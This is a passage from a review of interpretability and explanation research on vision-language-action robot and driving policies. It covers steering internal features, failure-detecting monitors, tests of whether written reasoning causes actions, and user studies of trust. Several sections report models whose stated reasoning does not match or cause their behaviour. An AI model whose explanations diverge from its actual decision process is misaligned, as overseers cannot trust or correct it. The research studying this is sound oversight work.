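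In the same test on π0.5, holding the feature named "move +x" at a high strength unexpectedly reduced the share of steps in the +x direction from 36% to 6%. With random features, the share was 48%. Another feature tended to be active during movement in the opposite direction, but not reliably enough to be given a name. Steering it moved the arm along +x on every step, and the policy's success rate dropped from 100% to zero.

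Prediction and effect can have opposite signs. Heaters tend to be on in cold rooms, but switching one on makes a room warmer. Something similar may happen inside π0.5, although Ahmed and colleagues don't identify the mechanism. They calculated which change in the activity would push the action toward +x, and found that every direction that predicted the movement pointed slightly against that change. This was also true of directions fitted to labelled data without an autoencoder, so the autoencoder didn't cause the mismatch.

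They conclude that the name still identifies the right quantity. This is reasonable if the name only describes what the robot is about to do, but it is not enough for an explanation that says the feature caused the movement. An engineer who used the feature to push an arm away from a person could push it toward them. Ahmed and colleagues' physical robot also ran a version of π0.5, but they did not try steering on it, so its features may have the same reversal, a different one or none.

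### Internal features on real recordings

The names carried over to hardware fairly well. Ahmed and colleagues trained new autoencoders on activity from a Franka Panda arm with a robotic hand. In one task, the robot puts a pot on a stove and then a lid on the pot. In the other, it stacks two cups inside a third. On the stove task, 28 features in the vision-language backbone still matched their names on held-out attempts, covering 14 concepts such as the direction of the arm's motion and whether the hand was about to close. On the cup task, 12 features did, covering six concepts. None of the layer's raw numbers qualified for a name under the same rule. Each task had only five held-out attempts, though, so it isn't known how well the names would hold in a different kitchen.

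*A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) offers broader evidence of the same kind. It studied MolmoBot, a VLA trained entirely in simulation, by moving one thing in the scene at a time and recording how the model's internal activity changed. It then found similar patterns in two other VLAs, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, using recordings of real robots from the DROID dataset.

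MolmoBot represents the distance to its target in two nearly independent ways, one for distances up to about 15 centimetres and one for greater distances. When the researchers erased the long-range version, they could still read short distances from the model's activity almost as well as before. Someone who had found only the long-range version might wrongly conclude that the policy loses track of the target just as the gripper reaches it.

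When the researchers froze the simulated arm while it was reaching for an object, the policy's internal activity shifted toward the pattern for grasping, and the policy became more likely to command the gripper to close. An explanation that the policy was in its grasping phase would accurately describe its internal state but not the physical situation, because the arm had not reached the object. Real arms pause whenever a network connection stalls or a safety system intervenes, so this would be worth testing on hardware. The test on the DROID recordings can't show whether the same shift happens there, because it was open-loop.

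### Detecting failures, in simulation and on a robot

MIND also uses its named features to raise an alarm when an attempt is going wrong. It tracks whether each feature is active, how much of the time it has been active over three recent periods, and how often it has switched on and off. A simple model turns these numbers into a failure score, and the alarm goes off when the score stays high for three frames in a row. Ahmed and colleagues compared this with a monitor that uses the policy's full internal activity, without named features.

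| π0.5 setting | Failures / successes scored | AUROC, full activity | AUROC, named features | AUROC, best preset variant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO simulation, four tasks | 77 / 88 | 0.988 | 0.991 | – |
| Real robot, stove | 11 / 8 | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.84 |
| Real robot, cups | 14 / 8 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 0.70 |

In simulation, the named features caught 99% of failures, with false alarms in 3% of successful attempts. Both monitors did much worse on the robot, so the problem isn't specific to autoencoders. With so few attempts, only the score of 0.84 is clearly better than chance, and it is probably too high. Ahmed and colleagues fixed several variants of the monitor in advance, so they couldn't adjust one to fit the results, but they report the best variant for each task, which favours lucky scores. A different variant scored best on each task, and another that had done well with OpenVLA scored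 0.68 on the stove task and 0.43 on the cups task.

They attribute the drop to how the robot's failed attempts ended. An operator stopped the arm about two seconds after an attempt went wrong, so only 9% to 14% of the frames in a failed attempt came after the failure began. In simulation, failed attempts ran until time was up, and that share was 64% to 66% for OpenVLA.

To check whether the small number of attempts could explain the drop instead, Ahmed and colleagues drew random subsets of OpenVLA's simulated attempts with the same numbers of failures and successes as on the robot. The median AUROC stayed between 0.86 and 1.00, so a small sample alone doesn't seem to cause such a drop. Another simulated experiment, with a third VLA called LingBot-VLA, also fits their explanation. They scored only the first few frames of each attempt. AUROC was 0.72 for a task in which failing arms never reached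 the bell they were supposed to press, but only 0.58 for lifting a pot, where most failures happened after the scored frames. A monitor can therefore do badly even without a reality gap if the frames it scores include too little of the failure.

Still, two seconds is about 40 steps at the robot's speed, and the simulated alarm for π0.5 typically came 10 steps after a failure began. Simulated and real steps may not be directly comparable, but a monitor as good as the simulated one might have caught many of the robot's failures in time. The early stops may have hurt the monitor more during training, because eleven stove failures of 40 steps each give it only about 440 steps of failure to learn from. A direct test would be to cut the simulated failures off after two seconds, retrain the monitor on them, and see whether its score falls to the same level.

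Even that would leave many other differences. The simulated π0.5 had a simple gripper and failed because Ahmed and colleagues had moved and rotated the objects. The real one had a six-jointed hand, was fine-tuned separately for each task, and performed different tasks. All 11 stove failures involved the lid, and all 14 cup failures came from a single arrangement of the objects, so a monitor could score well on the cups by recognising that arrangement. The simulated monitor also read three layers in two parts of the network, while the robot's main monitor read one layer in one part. The drop from 0.991 to 0.70 combines the effects of all these differences with the effect of moving to hardware.

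The better robot results would be useful in practice if further tests confirmed them. On the stove task, the best variant caught 8 of 11 failures, typically two seconds before the operator stopped the arm, and raised one false alarm in eight successful attempts. On the cup task, it caught 8 of 14 failures, including all six attempts that failed on the second cup but none of the four that failed on the first cup.

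### Why the written diagnoses were weak

An alarm is only a warning. To turn it into an explanation, MIND works out which concepts raised the score. In the basic version, the score s is a weighted sum of the tracked numbers z_j, so

s − s̄ = Σ w_j (z_j − z̄_j)

where the bars mark averages over successful attempts. This is the formula for a Shapley attribution with a linear policy, applied to the alarm instead of the policy. It says exactly why the alarm went off, but not whether the same features made the robot fail. The simulated score of 0.991 came from a monitor based on decision trees, which this formula doesn't cover.

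A language model then writes a short note based on which concepts were active and when. For example, if "gripper closing next" is active while "gripper near the bowl" is off, it writes that the policy decided to close the gripper too early, which a camera can't show.

The notes were poor at identifying even the type of failure. For OpenVLA in simulation, they gave the right type for 15 of 48 failures, while a mechanical rule applied to the same record was right for 16. On one set of tasks, the alarm separated failures from successes perfectly (AUROC 1.00), but the notes gave the right type for only 2 of 19 failures. For π0.5 in simulation, the notes were right a third of the time.

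On the real robot, the hand hid the lid in three of the stove failures, so Ahmed and colleagues could score only eight. The note was right for three of these eight, and for only one when the language model received the full record instead of a reduced one. Detection was much worse on hardware than in simulation, while diagnosis was weak in both. In the cup task, the note was right for four of ten failures, but it also described at least six of the eight successful attempts as abnormal.

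Most of the notes matched the record. On OpenVLA, 85% to 89% of the language model's statements about grasping, holding, placing and moving matched the features it had been given. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the concepts are the limit, because they don't cover enough stages of a task to distinguish types of failure. On the robot, features labelled as holding the lid were also briefly active in attempts where the robot never grasped it, so the language model confused a lid the robot had never picked up with one it had failed to place.

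The naming rule may also make the note unreliable about which concepts the policy lacks. The note lists a concept as not represented when no feature named for it becomes active. But a feature can be named for a concept and still be inactive 95% of the time that the concept is true, so its inactivity is weak evidence that the policy did not represent the concept. On the robot, a simple classifier trained on the full activity could detect every concept almost perfectly, including those with few or no named features. The policy may well have represented the grasp in a form that the named features missed.

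These scores also don't test the most interesting claim. Simulator data can show that the robot never grasped the bowl, but not whether the policy misjudged the bowl's position or closed the gripper too early. To test this, researchers would have to cause each error deliberately, perhaps by shifting the camera image in some attempts and forcing an early "close" decision in others, and then check whether the notes can be used to distinguish the two errors.

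### Are most features memorised?

Reading features helps explain a new failure only if they mean the same thing in new situations. Swann and colleagues found that most don't. They could interpret 95 of 120 randomly sampled features, but many were tied to one scene or a few nearly identical episodes. They labelled 30 features by hand as general or memorised, then trained a classifier to sort the rest using measures such as the share of episodes in which a feature was active and how long it stayed on.

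The classifier labelled 97% of features as memorised in the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on LIBERO, and 99.6% in OpenVLA. The figure was 89% in the version of π0.5 fine-tuned on DROID, whose recordings of real robots cover far more tasks and scenes than LIBERO. Swann and colleagues take this as a sign that varied data produce more general features. However, they trained a separate classifier for each dataset, so part of the difference may come from the classifiers.

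Ahmed and colleagues argue that this result came from the method Swann and colleagues used, which averaged the activity for all the image patches and words at each moment into one list before training the autoencoder. Most of that average comes from image patches, so it mainly reflects what the scene looks like. A signal such as "about to close the gripper", which appears in only a few places, could easily get lost. When Ahmed and colleagues trained on each patch and word separately, they found features whose names still fit in new layouts and, for OpenVLA, on a task that was not in the autoencoder's training data.

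By their own numbers, the disagreement is smaller than it sounds. In OpenVLA, between 28 and 59 features kept their names at new starting positions, depending on the set of tasks, which we calculate is at most 0.4% of the 16,384 features in each autoencoder. Swann and colleagues classed 42 of 9,389 OpenVLA features as general, which is also about 0.4%. The figures don't measure the same thing, since a feature without a name may follow a general concept that wasn't on the list. But both are compatible with a policy with a small number of general features among thousands of narrow or unidentified ones.

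The two groups also set different standards for "general". Swann and colleagues call a feature general if it responds to the same kind of event across many tasks and scenes. Ahmed and colleagues require a feature's name to hold in new episodes from the same family of tasks, which often share a table and a set of objects. A feature could therefore meet Ahmed and colleagues' standard but not that of Swann and colleagues. Swann and colleagues acknowledge that their classifier can also mislabel a general feature as memorised because the event it responds to is rare.

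A third possibility is that autoencoders break general quantities into narrow pieces. *Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) gave each feature a block of three numbers instead of one. A block can record both the presence of a quantity and its value, such as how far the gripper is open. Ordinary autoencoders trained on the same data often split such a quantity among several features, each covering part of the range. A feature that covers only a small part would be active in few episodes and could look memorised, even if the policy used the whole quantity everywhere.

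The researchers also criticise the averaging and avoided it by training on about 52 million separate pieces of activity. Swann and colleagues tried a version with less averaging and found the features promising but generally harder to interpret. Settling the question would require training both kinds of autoencoder on the same recordings and testing the features in scenes that neither was trained on.

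None of this evidence comes from steering a physical robot. Grant and colleagues' comparison of VLA studies lists Swann and colleagues as using a physical platform, but Swann and colleagues used only recordings from that platform. They steered only in simulation and state that they did not test on hardware. Five of the seven studies in the comparison therefore include a hardware test.

### Using internal features to change a physical robot

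Two other projects used what they found inside a VLA to decide how to train it, then ran the retrained model on a real arm. In *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025) call their method Robotic Steering, although it doesn't change the policy's activity at run time. The method looks for attention heads (parts of the network that combine information from different places in the input) that matter for a particular task. A head scores well if moments when its activity is similar also call for similar actions. Mitra and colleagues then used 20 demonstrations to fine-tune only the 20 best of 144 heads and some connected parts of the network.

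The experiments covered five tasks on a Franka arm with two VLAs, with 40 trials for each combination. The selective method beat the usual approach of fine-tuning all the heads in nine of the ten comparisons. The largest gain was in pressing a button, where π0 succeeded in 30 trials with the selective method and 18 with the usual one. The exception was π0.5 on the same task, with 34 successes for the selective method and 36 for the usual one.

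These closed-loop hardware results measure whether the robot does its job, not whether the explanation of the heads is correct. Training fewer parts of a network can help for other reasons, such as preserving more of what it had already learned. Comparing ways to choose the heads is more informative. When Mitra and colleagues chose the heads whose disruption did the most harm, success at putting a marker in a mug was 15%, compared with 80% for the heads chosen by their own method. Disrupting a head is the more direct test of whether the policy currently relies on it, so the result suggests that the best heads to retrain aren't necessarily the ones that explain the policy's present behaviour.

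The research on multi-dimensional features came closer to testing an explanation. One experiment redirected a policy from one object to another by changing features at a single word of the instruction. For example, a policy told to put an apple in a basket would reach for a banana. Over 60 trials, changing an average of 2.3 block features got the substitute object into the basket 56 times, compared with 45 times for a similar number of ordinary autoencoder features. The test was closed-loop, but it is unclear from the paper whether the trials used a physical arm.

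The other experiment used a real robot. The researchers found a feature in π0.5 that seemed to be active when the robot was recovering from a missed grasp. In labelled recordings from their own robot, the feature was active at 56 of 81 recovery moments and at none of 25 successful grasps. They then searched the DROID training data for other moments when the feature was strongly active, and found them in 6.5% of episodes. If those moments had taught the policy to recover, a policy trained without them should be worse at recovering.

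They retrained π0.5 so that it did not learn from the actions at those moments, which made up 1.38% of the training signal. To test recovery, a person closed the robot's gripper just before a grasp, and the researchers timed how long the policy took to reopen it. In the paper's text, the average time rises from 1.89 to 14.25 seconds over five trials per method, but in its results table it rises from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials. In the table, removing a similar amount of data chosen at random or by three other methods gave delays of 3.45 to 5.74 seconds. The retrained policy also completed all 20 ordinary trials, compared with 90% for the original, so it had not become worse at everything.

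This is unusually good evidence for an explanation on hardware, because the researchers predicted a specific change in behaviour, a physical robot then showed it, and other ways of choosing the data had much less effect. It supports an explanation of where the behaviour came from, but doesn't establish that the feature itself makes the gripper reopen, because the researchers used the feature only to choose training data and didn't change it while the robot ran. They also trained one policy per method, all from the same random seed, so another round of training could give a different delay.

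## Tests of stated reasoning in simulators and on recorded drives

A policy's written reasoning is much easier to read than its internal features, and developers often present it as a way for people to check and correct the robot's plan. Whether the text also explains the robot's behaviour depends on how it is connected to the action.

### Cause, accompaniment or justification

Suppose the arm from the bowl example writes that it should close the gripper, and then closes it. The text may have caused the action, in which case different text would have led to a different movement. The policy may instead have computed the text and the action independently from the same camera image. Or it may have chosen the action before writing anything, and then produced text that justified the choice.

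The text matches the action in all three cases, so we can't distinguish them by checking whether the two agree. Replacing the text while keeping the image and the instruction the same can show whether the text caused the action. To tell an accompaniment from a justification, we would need another intervention, such as steering the internal decision to close the gripper and checking whether the text changes too. The cases can also be mixed. For example, the text might determine which object the arm reaches for, while the image alone determines when the gripper closes.

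*VLADriveBench* (Nguyen, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested three driving models in CARLA, a driving simulator, and found a clear case of a model's text agreeing with its actions without influencing them. ORION's text and actions agreed most often. Within 10 metres of a crossing pedestrian, they agreed 92% of the time, compared with 47% for Alpamayo 1.5, a ten-billion-parameter model from NVIDIA. Much of Alpamayo's disagreement came from timing, because the car braked early and the text kept calling for braking after the car had almost stopped.

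Replacing the text gave the opposite ranking. Nguyen and colleagues took a passage that ORION had written before braking and inserted it at every step on an empty road, which shortened the planned path by an average of 0.44 metres. Shuffling the passage's words into nonsense shortened the path by 0.43 metres, and repeating the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.85 metres, so ORION's path depended on the text but not on its meaning.

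With Alpamayo 1.5, the meaning of the text affected the planned path. Text about a pedestrian or a car ahead shortened the path, and text about accelerating lengthened it. In a closed-loop test, text about a car that wasn't there left the vehicle 20 metres behind its usual position after about six seconds. As a control, the researchers put each model's own text through the same replacement procedure, and the planned paths did not change.

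The inserted text only sometimes overrode the image. When it described the road as clear, Alpamayo 1.5 hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the road in three of four, but it still stopped for a car blocking the lane. These effects are probably larger than they would be on a real road. NVIDIA trained Alpamayo on real driving, and the unfamiliar simulated images may have made it rely more on text.

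### Restoring the right words

DeepThinkVLA, a policy for robot arms, writes a short passage about the scene and the next movement, outputs ten actions, and then writes again. In *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions*, Trinh, Azam and colleagues (2026) tested it on the ten tasks of LIBERO-Goal, which share one simulated scene, so only language determines the goal. They replaced the names of objects in the instruction, in the policy's text, or in both. For example, "turn on the stove" could become "turn on the cream cheese box". They ran 600 rollouts per condition.

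| Instruction | Text before acting | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The policy's own | 97.3% |
| Correct | The policy's own, with objects swapped | 76.5% |
| Objects swapped | The policy's own, based on the wrong instruction | 11.5% |
| Objects swapped | What the policy writes when the instruction is correct | 59.3% |

The last two rows differ by 47.8 percentage points. Both used the same instruction and starting positions, so the text must have influenced the actions. Performance improved on every task, by 10 to 87 points.

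Before running the test, Trinh and colleagues predicted that the correct text would bring success back to within 5 to 15 points of normal, but it remained 38.0 points below normal. This may be because the policy also takes its goal directly from the instruction, or because two conflicting texts confuse it.

The size of the recovery is also hard to interpret. Inserting the correct text replaces the wrong text, so separating the effect of adding one from that of removing the other would require a test with no text. The insertion procedure also duplicated the markers around the text. The researchers found that this made little difference to the action, but they checked only one moment. The duplicates could have changed how often the arm succeeded, though they couldn't have directed it to the right object.

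This is good evidence that the policy uses the text as a second copy of the instruction, but weaker evidence that it follows the reasoning in the text. Trinh and colleagues had earlier tried other ways of corrupting the text, including reordering its sentences and reversing its direction words, and swapping the objects did the most damage.

### Correcting the wrong words

Karnik, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Helps Action*, tried to make the same policy's text more accurate. They trained a second model to estimate, as the policy writes, how likely the finished text is to be correct, and to push the policy toward better words when that likelihood is low. This raised the share of correct statements about whether the gripper was holding something from 69.3% to 90.2%, but the success rate over 1,509 rollouts changed little, from 78.9% to 78.3%. The corrections changed the outcome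 of 145 rollouts, 77 of them from success to failure.

The researchers then replaced the text completely in 100 rollouts. The policy succeeded in 86% of them with its own text, 89% with correct text, 90% with gibberish and 91% with no text. None of these differences was statistically reliable, although the test could have missed an effect of up to about 10 percentage points. Replacing the text changed the gripper command in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, but gibberish changed it about as often as meaningful edits did.

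Karnik and colleagues also compared the policy's stated intentions with the movement of its fingers. When the stated intention was to grasp or release, the fingers moved that way during the next ten actions 9.0% of the time and the opposite way 14.9% of the time. In the remaining cases, they hardly moved. Some of these cases may have occurred because the arm needed more than ten actions to reach an object before grasping it, but the opposite movements are harder to explain this way.

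Differences between the tasks explain much of the conflict with the earlier result. Trinh and colleagues gave the policy a wrong instruction, so the correct goal appeared only in the text. In Karnik and colleagues' experiment, the instruction was correct and the cameras could show whether the gripper was holding anything, so the text could add little. Trinh and colleagues' results with a correct instruction fit this account. Swapping objects in the text lowered performance by 19.3 points on LIBERO-Goal in an earlier set of runs, but by only 3.2 to 6.2 points on the other three suites, where less of the goal depends on language.

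The choice of measure matters too, because a policy can change its gripper command without changing whether it eventually succeeds. But the two groups' success rates still disagree. When Karnik and colleagues changed the identity of objects in the text, success was 87%, one point higher than with the original text, and their confidence interval rules out a loss of more than 5 points. The average loss across Trinh and colleagues' four suites was about 8 points. If the 100 rollouts came evenly from those suites, the choice of tasks can't explain the disagreement. The two groups edited the text differently, and Karnik and colleagues also varied the lighting and textures. Running both kinds of edit on the same tasks, with an empty text as a control, would show which difference matters.

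Policies also differ in how much they respond to corrections. Karnik and colleagues applied their method to Alpamayo 1.5 in 888 simulated scenes that NVIDIA had reconstructed from real drives. The share of correct texts rose from 75.9% to 90.0%, and the car's greatest distance from the real drive's path fell from an average of 28.0 metres to 26.4 metres.

The effect on safety is less certain. The researchers emphasise a 30% drop in collisions, but that figure covers only the 300 scenes where the uncorrected model had strayed furthest from the real path. Choosing the scenes where one model did worst tends to favour whatever it is compared with. From their percentages, we calculate that collisions fell from 46 to 32 in those scenes but rose from 98 to 104 in the other 588. Over all 888 scenes, the reduction was not statistically reliable.

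### Better paths without better reasons

Tests on recorded drives are open-loop, so no car follows the planned path, but in a reconstructed scene the simulated car can act on its plan.

Alpamayo's developers tried to make its text causal by training it on texts that each name a specific driving decision and include only the factors that motivated it (*Alpamayo-R1*, 2025). This teaches a model to write about causes, but it doesn't guarantee that the text causes the path, because the model can also learn to plan the path directly from the images.

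Foutter and colleagues compared two training stages of Alpamayo on 200 recorded samples. The earlier version had learned by imitating annotated drives, and the later one was also trained with reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether the two versions' texts differed in substance and whether each text fitted the scene. The researchers compared these judgements with the path error, the average distance between the planned path and the human driver's path.

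The sideways error fell most reliably when the later version's text was better. But the paths also often improved when the text was no better, and sometimes when it was worse, so good driving is poor evidence of good reasoning. The text may still influence the path, since reinforcement learning could have made the model better at turning the same text into a path.

Other studies have found many texts that don't fit the scene or the path. *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?* (Mayumu, Deng and Mukala, 2026) analysed 300 outputs from Alpamayo R1, an earlier model than Alpamayo 1.5. The text matched the scene in 42.5% of them and the planned path in 48.3%. *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026) checked 150 outputs of Alpamayo 1.5 by hand, using scenes reconstructed from real drives. It judged 100 of the texts reliable, and the planned path followed 74 of those. The two studies used different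 scenes and scoring methods, so the higher figures for Alpamayo 1.5 don't necessarily mean that it is better.

A mismatch between text and path can be a useful warning even if nobody knows whether the text causes the path. Among the reliable texts, Yu and colleagues found that 7 of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with 2 of the 74 matching ones. They also cite an experiment that disturbed the sensor inputs of Alpamayo R1, in which paths deviated 5.3 times as much when the text changed as when it didn't. We would expect this if the text controlled the path, but also if the degraded image affected both separately.

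### Five consistency checks

Foutter and colleagues divide a driving model's output into a scene description, a justification, a named manoeuvre and a path. They check whether:

1. the description fits the camera images;
2. the justification follows from the description;
3. the manoeuvre follows from the justification;
4. the path carries out the manoeuvre;
5. the path also does what the justification calls for.

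The fifth check catches a path that technically carries out the manoeuvre but ignores the reason for it. If R(u, v) is 1 when two parts are consistent and 0 when they aren't, the overall score is the product over the five pairs:

F = ∏ R(u, v)

A single inconsistency therefore makes the score 0.

Foutter and colleagues define a strictly faithful model as one in which each part depends only on the part before it, so the images can affect the path only through the text. With a perfect judge, such a model would pass every check. Passing is therefore necessary for strict faithfulness but not sufficient, because the bowl policy could sometimes pass all five checks while the mug determined when the gripper closed.

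The first check measures accuracy about the world rather than faithfulness, so an explanation can fail it and still be faithful in a looser sense. On one empty simulated road, Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo 1.5 generated text about nonexistent speed bumps and animals, and it got stuck in all four trials. When they replaced its text with text about accelerating, it finished every time. The false text would fail the first check, but it was probably part of the reason the car stopped.

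To improve consistency, Foutter and colleagues trained a model called Pinocchio to perform the five checks and used its scores as a reward when training their planner. On about 20,000 recorded drives in Germany, 61.4% of the planner's outputs passed every check, compared with 57.5% for a planner rewarded for reasoning like an expert and 43.4% for one rewarded only for accurate paths. They report these gains as 4% and 18%, although both are differences in percentage points. Their planner's path error was 4.32 metres, slightly worse than the 4.17 metres of the planner rewarded only for accuracy.

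Google's Gemini model both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored these outputs, so the planner may have learned partly to write what Gemini accepts. Gemini agreed with the majority of human annotators in 87% to 95% of cases, depending on the check, so this effect is unlikely to explain the whole 18-point gain, but it could matter for a gain of 4 points. The planner outperformed its closest rival only at making the path match the text, while the rival was better at describing the scene and drawing a justification from it.

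### Adding a hazard to the picture

Foutter and colleagues also used Gemini to add hazards, such as fires, oncoming vehicles and falling cyclists, to 66 recorded scenes. A faithful planner should respond to the hazard in both its text and its path. Their planner did this, with a path that matched its stated reason, in 7.6% of scenes, compared with 4.6% for Alpamayo 1.5. They describe this as a 1.6-fold improvement, but by our calculation the difference is five scenes against three, which could easily be chance.

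When path and text were scored separately, the planner's path responded appropriately in 21 scenes, but its text in only 12. In at least nine scenes, then, the path responded to the hazard but the text gave no suitable account of it. This is a substantial failure, because the planner had been trained specifically for consistency.

Even a perfect score would not show whether the text affects the path, because the edited image can affect both. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) also modifies scenes and scores both a model's answers and its planned path, so it has the same limitation. A direct test would keep the image fixed and replace only the text, which is possible with recorded data.

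Recorded data can't show the consequences of a mistake, because other drivers don't react to the planned path and small steering errors can't build up. Foutter and colleagues name closed-loop simulation as the next step for their planner.

### When the text arrives late

Embodied chain-of-thought (ECoT) policies write out a plan, the current subtask, the next movement and the positions of objects before every action, which may take too long for a moving robot. *Fast ECoT* (Duan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original version took about 5 seconds per action in tests. Reusing text from the previous step and generating the parts of the new text in parallel reduced this to 2.2 seconds. An asynchronous version, in which the robot acts as soon as an action is ready while the text updates in the background, took 0.7 seconds.

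To measure faithfulness, the researchers stopped the policy after the first i parts of its reasoning and forced it to choose an action, A_i. They compared this with the action A that it chose after all the parts:

AF_i = ‖A_i − A‖₁

This is the sum of the absolute differences between the two actions. The larger it is, the more the rest of the text changed the action.

The asynchronous version generally had lower scores. Duan, Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the text and the action are further apart in time. If the text gives the bowl's position from two seconds ago and the camera shows the bowl has moved, a policy that ignores the text may do better than one that follows it. An operator reading the screen would also see reasons that refer to an earlier scene.

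One weakness of the measure is that it counts any change in the action, even one that doesn't fit the meaning of the text. For example, it would count ORION's response to a repeated word as dependence on the model's reasoning.

Duan, Zhang and colleagues measured faithfulness only in simulation. On a physical Franka arm, they measured speed and success. The asynchronous version succeeded in 70.0% of trials and the original in 64.0%. Developers who choose a version by its performance on the robot could therefore pick the one whose text has less influence on its actions.

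### Checking actions against the plan

A method can make a robot's actions match its written plan without testing whether the plan caused them. Wu, Li and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Do What You Say* that a policy could write a correct plan, such as picking up the soup, and then reach for the cream cheese. In their method, the policy generates up to ten possible action sequences for each step of its plan. A predictor estimates how each sequence would end, and GPT-4o compares an image of the predicted result with the plan. The robot executes the first sequence that passes.

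The method succeeded in 94% to 97% of rollouts on ten long LIBERO tasks. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, it succeeded in 45%, more than 17 points above the next-best method.

This gives the text a causal role, because a different plan would lead the checker to accept a different sequence. But the plan only affects which candidate the checker accepts, so it doesn't explain why the policy proposed reaching for the cream cheese.

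Predicting outcomes accurately is the main obstacle to using the method on a real robot. Wu and colleagues did not test it on hardware. They ran every candidate in a copy of the simulator, which gave nearly perfect predictions. They suggest that a physical robot could use a digital twin or a learned world model, a network that predicts what the cameras will show after an action. If either wrongly predicted that a slippery can would stay in the gripper, the checker could approve a grasp that then failed.

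The closest thing to a closed-loop hardware test used the original ECoT policy on a physical arm. Trinh and colleagues report that its success rate on the hardest tasks rose from 32% to 80% when its text was rewritten once per attempt using human feedback. Changing the text can therefore redirect a policy, but the corrections also added information that the policy didn't have. We can't tell from this result whether the uncorrected text explained what the policy normally did.

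No published hardware test appears to have replaced a robot's reasoning with shuffled, empty or contradictory text and scored the resulting movements. No road test appears to have checked whether a driving model's stated reasons cause its actions. The evidence on Alpamayo comes entirely from simulators and recorded drives.

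## Studies with people: videos, virtual robots and physical robots

Text that has no influence on a robot's actions might still help the person supervising it. Testing this requires a study with people, and most such studies show the robot on a screen. No published study appears to have given the same explanation of a learned policy to one group watching a screen and another standing beside the robot. Readers therefore have to judge whether any benefit carries over from screen to physical robot using separate studies and comparisons of other kinds of robot behaviour.

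### Four outcomes, and why more trust can be worse

Researchers mainly measure four things. They test understanding by asking people why the robot acted as it did, and prediction by asking what it will do next. They test repair by asking people to name or carry out a fix for a fault. They usually measure trust with a questionnaire.

*Explainable Embodied Agents Through Social Cues* (Wallkötter, Tulli and colleagues, 2021), a review of 32 papers, found that trust gets the most attention. In its tables, nine papers found that explanations raised trust, none found that they lowered it, one found no reliable effect, and eight reported on trust without a statistical test.

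This is a little worrying, because a good explanation should sometimes lower trust. Wachowiak, Celiktutan and colleagues, in *A Survey of Evaluation Methods and Metrics for Explanations in Human–Robot Interaction*, give the example of a robot that makes the right decision for the wrong reason. Someone who learns the reason should trust the robot less.

The arm that times its grip by the mug is such a robot. Suppose it picks up the bowl nine times out of ten with the mug in place and two times out of ten without it. An operator who keeps reading "The bowl is directly below the gripper" may start to trust the arm and stop watching it. If somebody then takes the mug away, this operator will be slower to press stop than one who never saw an explanation. A faithful explanation would have lowered the operator's trust only on tables without a mug. Trust is warranted when it matches how reliable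 the robot is in the current situation. Researchers can't tell from a questionnaire score whether trust is warranted unless they compare the score with the robot's actual success rate.

Wachowiak and colleagues add that neither people's opinions nor their performance can establish whether an explanation is faithful.

### Simulated failures and recorded robots

In *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021) tested whether explanations help non-experts get a robot working again. They simulated a Fetch robot moving objects such as a milk carton from a table to a kitchen counter, and created 30 failures from six causes and five objects. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched short animations of the failures and chose a cause and a solution for each.

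Everyone first judged six failures without help and then twelve more in one of five conditions. One group still received no explanation. The other four groups read which action had failed, and three of them also read the reason, the last action that had succeeded, or both. The fullest explanation was that the robot had finished scanning but couldn't find the object because it was hidden from view.

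Das and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded ten who had made no mistakes in the first stage, which left 13 to 15 per group. They measured how much each person improved between the two stages. People who read the reason improved more at identifying causes than people who read no explanation (p = 0.0012, where p is the probability of a difference at least this large if explanations had no effect) or only which action had failed (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing solutions than people who read no explanation (p = 0.007), but the overall effect of including reasons on choosing solutions was not statistically significant.

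The fullest explanations also helped with failures that people couldn't see, such as a software fault. This benefit seems the most likely to carry over to a physical robot, because someone in the kitchen can find a hidden milk carton without any explanation by walking around the table, but can't find a software fault that way.

In a second study, with 41 people, Das and colleagues replaced their hand-written explanations with ones generated by a neural network. The generated explanations helped people identify causes about as well as the hand-written ones. People who saw them also chose better solutions than people who saw no explanation, but the difference was not quite significant (p = 0.06). The researchers had picked the best of ten trained networks using the same simulated office failures that they showed participants, so the generated explanations may have been more accurate than they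 would be in a new setting.

In both studies, participants "assisted" the robot by choosing an answer on a web page. They did not have to move the milk carton, and the robot did not try again after they answered.

In *A tale of two explanations*, Edmonds, Gao and colleagues (2019) used a physical robot, but their 150 participants only watched recordings of it. The robot had learned to open medicine bottles from 64 human demonstrations. It chose its actions by combining a planner, which represented the sequences of actions that tend to open a bottle, with a model that used the forces on its gripper.

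Each participant watched the robot open a bottle once and fail once. One group of 30 saw only the video. The others also saw the planner's steps, the gripper forces, or both in real time, or a written summary at the end. Participants then rated from 0 to 100 how much they trusted the robot to open a bottle, and predicted its next action in a new video that had no explanation.

Seeing both displays raised trust by about 0.6 standard deviations and prediction accuracy by about 0.85, compared with seeing the video alone (calculated from the reported test statistics). Showing only the planner's steps also improved both. Showing only the forces had no reliable effect on either, although the force model had opened the bottle with the most difficult lock more often than the planner had. How much a display raised trust was therefore a poor guide to how much the model behind it helped the robot succeed.

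Every group saw the same robot succeed once and fail once, so the differences in trust came entirely from the displays. Comparing the trust ratings with the robot's success rates over 31 attempts at each bottle would have shown which group's trust was closest to being warranted. Edmonds and colleagues instead treat prediction accuracy as a second measure of trust. But a person can correctly predict that a robot is about to fail, and in their own data the written summary improved prediction without raising trust.

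### What virtual reality can stand in for

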